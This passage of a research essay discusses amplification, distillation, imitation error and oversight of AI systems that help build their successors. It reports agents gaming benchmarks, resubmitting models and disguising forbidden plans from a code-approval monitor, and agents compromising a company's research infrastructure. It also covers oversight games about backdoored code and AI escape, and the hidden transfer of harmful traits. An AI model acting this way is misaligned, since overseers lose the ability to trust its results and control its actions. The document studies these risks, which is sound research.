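Chantiel's second argument is that repeated rounds compound errors. Each distillation produces a model slightly worse than the team it copies, and the next team relies on that model, so the losses multiply. If plain imitation does need amplification, Chantiel suggested doing it once, on a very large scale. A group of 100 or 1,000 imitated top researchers might be enough, since a few researchers often account for much of a field's progress. Chantiel thought that a large enough group of intelligent people, given unlimited time, could solve nearly anything that the endless tree of HCH could. If running so many imitators took too much computation, a second system could learn to predict the group's conclusion without running every member.

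### Losses across rounds

Suppose each round preserves a fixed fraction of the previous assistant's quality, measured, for example, by the share of questions the assistant handles as its designers intended.

| Share kept per round | Left after 10 rounds | Left after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |

These figures assume that nothing repairs a loss. Christiano expects repairs, because corrigible assistants invite correction, and Nesov hoped that repeated rounds would make different models converge. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, however, argues that although a single distillation may add only a little noise, repeated rounds can push the errors in one direction. Suppose the human asks several copies of the assistant for a plan and stops when one offers a plan they like. Distillation then favours whatever wins approval fastest,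 and after a few more rounds the assistants could be extremely good at manipulating the human. Searching for corrupted assistants adds a similar pressure, since a corrupted assistant may find it easier than an honest one to look spotless. These effects have much less opportunity to build up in a single round.

Amplification can also multiply failures before any distillation. If a team calls ten assistants, each with a 1% chance of behaving badly, and one bad reply ruins the result, the team fails about 10% of the time. Christiano warned in 2016 that repeated amplification could bring the chance of failure close to 1 even if it starts out tiny. If the first assistant fails once in a million times and every round calls ten assistants, the chance of failure is about 10% after five rounds and 63% after six, even with perfect distillation.

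But a single team of a million such assistants would also fail 63% of the time. This part of the loss depends on how many pieces of work go into an answer, and Chantiel's proposal doesn't reduce that number.

### Drift within a long run

The members of Chantiel's group would work for a long time, so their mistakes could also build up during the work. Ross and Bagnell (2010) explain in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this happens because an imitator's actions affect the situations it meets next. If an imitation driver drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, it reaches a position the human driver never let the car reach. It has no examples to copy there, so its next error is likely to be larger. Similarly, a research imitator that writes a wrong conclusion in its notes must continue from notes unlike any in its training data.

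In the worst case, every step after the first mistake is wrong. A longer run has more chances for a first mistake and more steps that the mistake can spoil, so the expected number of wrong steps grows roughly with the square of the run's length. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an imitator that never recovers gets about 5 steps wrong in a run of 100 and about 370 in a run of 1,000. One that recovers immediately would get about one step in 1,000 wrong.

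Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, confirm that this quadratic bound is correct for a given error rate, and that even an environment with three states can reach it. However, they show that the error rate itself can fall as recorded runs get longer if training uses the log-likelihood objective described earlier for behaviour cloning. Their proof considers the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at least once in a run. Until the first departure, both are in the same situations, so this chance is the same whichever of them is acting. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they obtain

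loss ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest total reward a run can earn, N is the number of policies the imitator could have learned, and n is the number of recorded runs. The length of a run does not appear. If every step earns a reward, R grows with length, and the loss grows in proportion to length instead of its square. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run.

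The improvement requires the imitator to use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the expert's choices are partly random and every step earns a reward, the number of recorded runs needed can still grow with the square of their length. The network must also be able to represent the expert exactly, which is the most serious condition for a limited imitator.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the case where no available network matches the expert exactly. Even if the best network is very close to the expert, ordinary training can select one whose error grows with the length of the sequence. Ignoring constant factors, the squared distance from the expert could be 0.0001 for the best network and 0.1 for the trained one over 1,000 steps. They proved that no objective that adds up a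 separate score for each step can avoid this growth in general. Another kind of estimator can, but it takes an impractical amount of computation.

One remedy is to train the imitator in the situations that its own actions lead to. In the method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), the imitator acts, the expert shows what they would have done in each situation, and the imitator trains on those corrections. For research, experts would have to work out what to do next in many projects that an imitator had already muddled for weeks. Iterated amplification provides a little of this correction, because the human in each round works with the current assistant and has to deal with its mistakes. A single round has no later stage at which this could happen.

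### Reliability amplification and shared mistakes

Engineers can make a calculation more reliable by running it three times and taking the majority answer. Christiano proposed something similar for AI assistants, which he calls reliability amplification:

1. Draw three assistants, each with a small chance ε of being bad.
2. Let them discuss the question and each propose an action.
3. Each assistant votes for every proposal it approves of.
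4. Choose at random among the proposals with the most votes.

If three assistants each have a small, independent chance ε of being bad, the chance that two or more are bad is about 3ε². The chance that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and the result then depends on whether the two good assistants can recognise a bad proposal. If they can't, the group picks it a third of the time and the risk stays at about ε. If they always can, a risk of 1% falls to about 0.03%. If they let the bad proposal through one time in ten, the risk falls to about 0.3%.

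Christiano gave several reasons why this is harder than repeating a calculation. Good assistants may all give different answers, and if nobody can tell one bad answer from 99 good ones, no vote can reduce the risk below 1%. In a long project, choosing one assistant's first action can commit the group to a plan that the others don't understand well enough to continue. A bad assistant that is much more intelligent than the others could dominate the discussion. Arguing also takes time away from the task, so the group becomes more reliable but less capable.

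The scheme therefore has to alternate between the two kinds of amplification and still make progress. For example, suppose a round of ordinary amplification adds 3 points of ability and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability step lowers ability by 2 points and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two ordinary rounds and one reliability step then add 4 points and leave the failure rate unchanged. If a reliability step only halved the failure rate, offsetting the extra failures from one ordinary round would take more than three steps and lose over 6 points, so the system would get worse. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that the balance would be favourable. If it wasn't, he thought, cascading failures could be fatal to the approach. Training on approval has some protection, because an overseer who is wrong 1% of the time changes the average reward only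 slightly, and a terrible action still scores badly.

Voting works best when the voters make different mistakes. If five imitators each answer correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 99.1% of the time. If they all fail on the same questions, the figure stays at 90%. If all five share half of their errors, the figure is about 95%, and adding more voters barely helps.

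Voting lowers accuracy on some questions. Suppose an imitator gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A majority vote of five is then right only 32% of the time. A reader of Christiano's proposal raised this problem. Christiano treats it separately as security amplification, which aims to make it harder to find inputs on which a system usually fails.

Copies of one imitator tend to share errors because they have the same parameters. They differ only in what they are given to read and in the random choices they make while writing. Voting among them therefore removes random errors but not shared ones. Imitating 1,000 different researchers would help if the imitations preserved the researchers' differences. But the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested varied less than the people they imitated, so 1,000 twins may provide far fewer than 1,000 independent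 opinions.

### A million steps without a mistake

When errors are mostly independent, voting can be very effective. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In the tests that inspired the experiment, language models working alone could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more.

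Their system, MAKER, asked a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each prompt gave the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. MAKER discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It completed the puzzle without an error.

If each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that a step comes out right is

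1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the lead that an answer needs. The table uses p = 99.9%, which is about the accuracy that Meyerson and colleagues found for short replies.

| Lead required | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that all 1,048,575 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks would need only slightly more votes. The calculation depends on errors being independent, and in two separate runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both. In the full puzzle, however, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding badly formatted replies instead of repairing them helped mainly by reducing the number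 of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle suited this method unusually well. A known strategy divided the work into steps, and a worker needed little beyond the current position to complete each one. Each step had one right answer, so votes could be compared by exact match. The experimenters also knew the correct moves, so they could measure the error rate before starting. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to devise one, and their main experiment tested only the former. They report promising early results from a version that also chooses how to split up long multiplications, but nobody can check a successor's design as easily as a multiplication.

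They also argue that splitting tasks this way could make AI safer, since small models with a narrow view are easier to monitor and less able to collude. Yudkowsky's objection to the Chinese Room Bureaucracy is about the same narrow view: a worker that sees only one move can't object to what the whole system is doing. Still, the experiment is good evidence for part of Chantiel's case, because MAKER is a single, very large amplification with no distillation, and it stayed reliable over a million steps.

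### Chains of overseers

Chantiel also assumes that a large round loses no more than a small one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined a related trade-off in a chain where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and measured how performance in each role changed with general ability. Performance and general ability are both expressed as Elo ratings, the scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. They then estimated how often the best possible chain would succeed when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

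| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The estimates fall further as the gap in ability widens.

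Every round has to succeed, so the chances multiply, as in Chantiel's argument. But using more rounds also makes each one easier, because the gap in ability between overseer and opponent is smaller. Suppose that an overseer has a 600-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, the final system is 1,200 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in the game. By the formula that Engels and colleagues use, the whole process succeeds 3% of the time with one round, 25% with two, 57% with seven and 42% with twenty. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, one round is best, but it succeeds only 0.1% of the time. More rounds therefore improve the overall chance of success only when overseeing an equal is fairly easy, and even then, adding rounds beyond a certain number reduces it.

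The percentages in the table are extrapolated from games with a single step of oversight, assuming independent steps. The opponents also behaved deceptively because they were instructed to. Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to checking a successor's design. In that game, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, rather than hid them better.

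*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes its approach as complementary to this work. It offers formal guarantees for overseeing a deployed AI that takes a series of actions, whereas the chain estimates concern how trust passes from one model to the next.

### One large round and its shortcut

If people ran Chantiel's whole group for every question, they would never have to distil it, and the main source of loss across rounds would disappear. But this would take much more computation. A thousand imitators working for 250 days would use 250,000 days of imitated work on one answer, while a person with distilled assistants might make five calls. That much computation could be justified for a few important decisions, such as whether to deploy a successor, but not for everyday work. The group would also have to learn through notes alone, which Byrnes considered a poor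 substitute for updating the imitators' parameters.

The learned shortcut is meant to reduce the computation required. Chantiel compared it to simulating gravity, where a program can treat a distant cluster of stars as one object and ignore bodies whose pull is negligible. The shortcut might likewise predict what a group of researchers would conclude and leave out people who would contribute nothing. But training such a shortcut is a form of distillation, so Chantiel's proposal replaces many small distillations with one very large one. The large one would have to keep more than 90% to beat ten rounds that each keep 99%.

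There are reasons to doubt that it would. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as a case where a network cannot represent what it copies, and here the teacher would be a thousand researchers. Each training example would also take 250,000 days of imitated work, so 10,000 examples would take 2.5 billion days. Chantiel recognised this difficulty and suggested that the shortcut could learn general techniques from smaller computations, but it would then have to work on much larger ones than it had trained on.

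The comparison with gravity is also weaker than it looks. By a known law, a star twice as far away pulls a quarter as hard, so a program can calculate in advance what it can safely ignore. Research has no similar law, and one person in a thousand may notice the flaw that changes everyone's verdict. A shortcut that skips people who usually contribute little could skip that person.

Despite these objections, the single round has one advantage: people can run the full group on a random sample of questions and compare its answers with the shortcut's. If 300 comparisons show no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of similar questions. In iterated amplification, the tenth assistant has to match a team that uses the ninth, so it can pass every comparison with that team even as the series drifts away from what the first team would have wanted. Developers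 could use this check in a scheme with a few rounds by occasionally comparing the latest assistant with a large group of the original imitators. The check would miss rare failures and any mistake that all the imitators share, and it would become less useful once the assistant could solve problems that the group could not.

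## What AI systems that help build their successors show

AI companies already use AI systems to help develop the next ones, although nobody has built a thousand faithful copies of researchers. These systems are language models that first learn to imitate people by predicting human text, which is behaviour cloning on a very large scale. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding code that passes its tests or answers that raters prefer. This helps turn a text predictor into an agent that can work alone for hours.

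Arguments about pure imitation therefore apply to these systems only in part. Cohen and Hutter argued that an accurate copy of people would not seize power, because people have never done so. But reward training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that no person would show. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that recent models exploit flaws in how people score their work, even in ordinary use. It also judges that systems trained purely by imitation would be far from competitive. Today's AI systems that do research show the combined effects of imitation and reward training, so when one misbehaves, it is hard to tell which kind of training was responsible.

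### Repairing faults that a program can score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can make other models safer. They built the agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each team of five agents one of ten faults to reduce in a small, freely available model. The faults included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

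Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and trained the small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks (standard tests), and the agent kept making new attempts for up to 48 hours. The agents resemble Christiano's short-lived workers because every attempt began in a fresh session, and an agent knew about earlier attempts only from its own notes and the team's shared forum and leaderboard. Without the forum, the team's score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once.

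These percentages measure how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues averaged these results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero overall. They also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

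For all ten faults, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. When tested with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through difficult simulated conversations, these methods reduced almost every fault. The agents needed several benchmarks, because methods they developed against only one did not generalise.

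Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each devising methods. The researchers covered seven of the faults, and on each one the agents overtook the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a typical random error of 2 points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was. Starting new teams of agents from a researcher's idea did not improve their results.

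This supports Chantiel's view that a system can improve an AI with few human judgements, as long as people have already turned those judgements into tests. People chose the faults and benchmarks here, and the agents mostly used published remedies. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Such faults could become dangerous in a more capable successor, and the agents would have no score to improve.

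A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of them. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score. In ten, an agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that approved its code (some attempts involved more than one of these). None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these 39 attempts. However, they say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the reviewer of the suspicious records, so the reviewer could share the researcher's blind spots.

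One smaller experiment comes much closer to an AI designing its successor. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten faults in an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet, scoring 158 to 156 on a general index of AI capabilities. Sonnet could create training data but could not change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and reached a safety score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full safety training.

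This is an impressive result for so little data, but it is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet was directly trying to raise the Petri score, which had been an independent check in the main experiment. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might want to do next. We also can't infer much from a gap of two points about what would happen if the successor were far more capable than its designer.

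### Research without a score

Benchmarks cannot test how well an agent chooses a hypothesis or decides what evidence would settle it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent built on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, further computing credits and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

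| Criterion | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to the human authors'. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also finished early, with more than half of their model budget unspent.

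Failing to notice flaws was only part of the agents' trouble. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments. In amplification, a group may likewise be able to recognise a bad result and still not know how to produce a good one.

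Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted these possible biases because they wanted reviewers who knew the subject thoroughly, and ordinary conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents. Nearly all the same failures appeared, so they probably were not specific to one model or one set of tools.

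These reviewers could spot the agents' mistakes because they had spent months on the same questions. No such reviewers would exist for a safety problem that nobody had solved. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI research on such problems could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI sabotages the work. People would then wrongly believe that they had a way to make the successor safe, whereas if the research had simply failed, they would at least know that they had none.

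### What the companies report

Two AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI now does. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. But people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

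Anthropic announced in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), the figure uses a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). Leading is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and more than 90% of the work was at this level or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

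Both companies were measuring themselves. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a survey of how its model was used, because the survey had problems with its sample size, questions and framing. METR added that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. Anthropic examined work records such as Slack messages for the newer figure, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). These records should be more reliable than a small survey, but they only show who did the work, not whether it was good.

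The figures on supervision are more informative about whether people can check each step. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in August. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for review, and people saw about 50 of them. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the company also plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own staff. Even with that access, people would be relying on other AI systems to choose what they review.

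### What a designer passes on

A designer can also give a successor traits that nobody intended. Cloud, Le and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025) told a language model that it loved owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

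Harmful traits spread in the same way. In another experiment, a model that had learned to behave badly wrote out solutions to mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only correct solutions with no sign of bad behaviour, but a model trained on them still gave seriously harmful answers to unrelated questions nearly 10% of the time, while comparison models did so less than 1% of the time.

The effect depends on whether the two models start with the same parameters. If they do, whatever gave the teacher its preference for owls also slightly changed everything else it writes, including its numbers. Training the student to match those numbers moves its parameters in the same direction as the teacher's, so the student picks up some of the preference. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for a single, very small training step. The trait generally did not transfer when the teacher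 and student came from unrelated base models, and it did not transfer when a model read the lists as part of its instructions without being trained on them.

This is a problem for distillation, because the obvious way to train each new assistant is to start from the same base model as the last. If one assistant has acquired a bad trait, its successor could inherit it from answers that look good to everyone who reads them. Using unrelated base models for the designer and the successor should prevent this hidden transfer, but it would not stop the successor from learning traits that are visible in the data. Training a model on its own output avoids importing traits from the designer, and about three-quarters of the methods in Chen and colleagues' main experiment did this. In the experiment with Opus 4.8, Sonnet's best training set came from simple templates and public datasets.

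### The least capable system that is good enough

An essay from Redwood Research considers deferring to AI systems when people can no longer check most of the work. Deferring means letting the systems do virtually all the work of building safer and more capable successors, handling outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Redwood recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, which it puts at roughly the level of the best human experts, because less capable systems are less likely to be scheming, easier to oversee and easier to stop if something goes wrong.

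According to the essay, the slower speed of weaker systems may matter little. They might already run more than 30 times faster than people, and people would need months to prepare the handover. A system that ran 500 times faster would do little to shorten those months. The first systems could also spend a long time, by their own standards, deciding whether to hand over to something more capable.

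The plan relies on a basin of attraction like the one Christiano described for corrigibility. Besides accepting correction, the systems have to be wise enough to avoid disastrous decisions, such as increasing capabilities faster than they can make them safe, and to make their successors wiser still. The essay's author is fairly confident that such a basin exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. AI systems do not yet reliably meet even the more modest requirement of acting corrigibly. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

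As a target for alignment, the essay suggests a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers, and invites readers to imagine them as emulated minds. This is close to the standard that an upload would meet, but the essay expects to reach it mainly by training and testing ordinary AI systems. It assumes that people have separately ruled out scheming, since a scheming system could behave well in every test. The remaining difficulty is getting good work on questions where people cannot easily tell good answers from bad ones. The essay suggests several ways to test for this:

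- Give the system a comparable problem in a field that people understand better, such as string theory, after removing the known results from its training data.
- See whether it can reproduce or improve on research that an organisation has never published.
- Train it with deliberately poor supervision, then judge it with much better supervision, to see how far it learned to exploit the supervisor's mistakes.
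- Let it run a long project before the handover. If it will later work for five months at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial already covers about four years of human work.

Kirgis and colleagues in effect ran a small version of the second test, and the agents failed. The third test may be the most useful for limited imitators, because it measures the gap between what the judge rewards and what people want. If the system behaves almost as well under poor supervision as under good supervision, people have some reason to expect it to behave well even when their best supervision is inadequate. But they still have to extrapolate to harder work, and in fields such as philosophy, checking several years of work may take people almost as long as doing it.

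The essay suggests that relying heavily, but not entirely, on imitation might reduce the harm done by faulty rewards. It also proposes distillation, which means building a slow but better-aligned system and training a fast one to match it, possibly repeatedly after the handover. This is very similar to iterated amplification. According to the essay, distillation would probably give some assurance about average behaviour but not about rare failures, which matter most when a system is choosing how to build the next one.

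### Where imitation stops being enough

In late 2022, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, and Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, discussed a case that is closer to pure imitation. Karnofsky's summary, *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, describes a hypothetical model about 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 that learns to predict text until it could replace a leading alignment researcher. Its developers then use only about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly as one such researcher would. Karnofsky chose this example because it seemed unusually safe. Both agreed that a fully faithful imitation would be safe, but they disagreed about what the training would produce.

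Soares's argument is about what happens when the researcher, Alice, runs out of routine work. Suppose she has been studying the parts of a neural network one by one. Until she finishes, the model can predict what she does using simple habits, such as moving on to the next part. Then she has to ask what she was trying to achieve and find a new approach. To predict what she does next, the model needs general habits, such as keeping track of its aim, removing obstacles and gaining resources or options that would help with almost any aim.

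Human writing is full of examples of these habits, and they work in new situations because they suit nearly every goal. Alice's decency is harder to learn. She does not murder strangers for their money, but neither would a sensible person with terrible goals, since it would usually be a bad plan. The model therefore cannot infer her decency from much of her good behaviour. A model that pursues its aims badly may also detect that it is losing options and correct itself, but nothing similar corrects a mistake about decency. Soares therefore expects the model either to learn enough to become dangerous or to aimlessly do things that only look like Alice's research. He was about 85% confident in this view.

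Karnofsky thought this could happen but was much less likely. The model would only need to avoid obviously dangerous actions, not understand everything Alice values, and he thought a realistic amount of training might teach it to avoid them. He also doubted that good research requires so much reflection. He thought a system might do excellent alignment work while remaining "dumb" in many other ways. This second disagreement may matter more, because Karnofsky said he would find reliable good behaviour much less plausible if the research did take the system so far from its training.

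Karnofsky also proposed evidence that should change Soares's mind. An AI that still seemed silly in important ways, trained with roughly the methods of the time, would have to be the main contributor to alignment research as impressive as some of the weaker papers on a list he gave. The work would have to show the AI really grappling with the problem and going beyond what people already knew. The agents of Chen and colleagues do not clearly meet this condition, since they mostly searched known kinds of methods for better scores. The behavior of Kirgis and colleagues' agents looks more like the wandering that Soares described, because they kept producing text and experiments without getting closer to an answer. But both views allow for systems that are not yet good enough, and today's models have had far more reward training than the imaginary one.

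A later reviewer of the discussion doubted that a small amount of reinforcement learning would be enough, given how much recent models had gained from it. The reviewer also thought Karnofsky was relying on the imitation being poor. An accurate copy of someone would take drastic action whenever that person would think it right, even in situations the person had never faced, and an inaccurate copy might misjudge when such a situation had arrived. The reviewer warned that there may be no level of accuracy low enough that the imitation never considers such actions and high enough that it can make discoveries.
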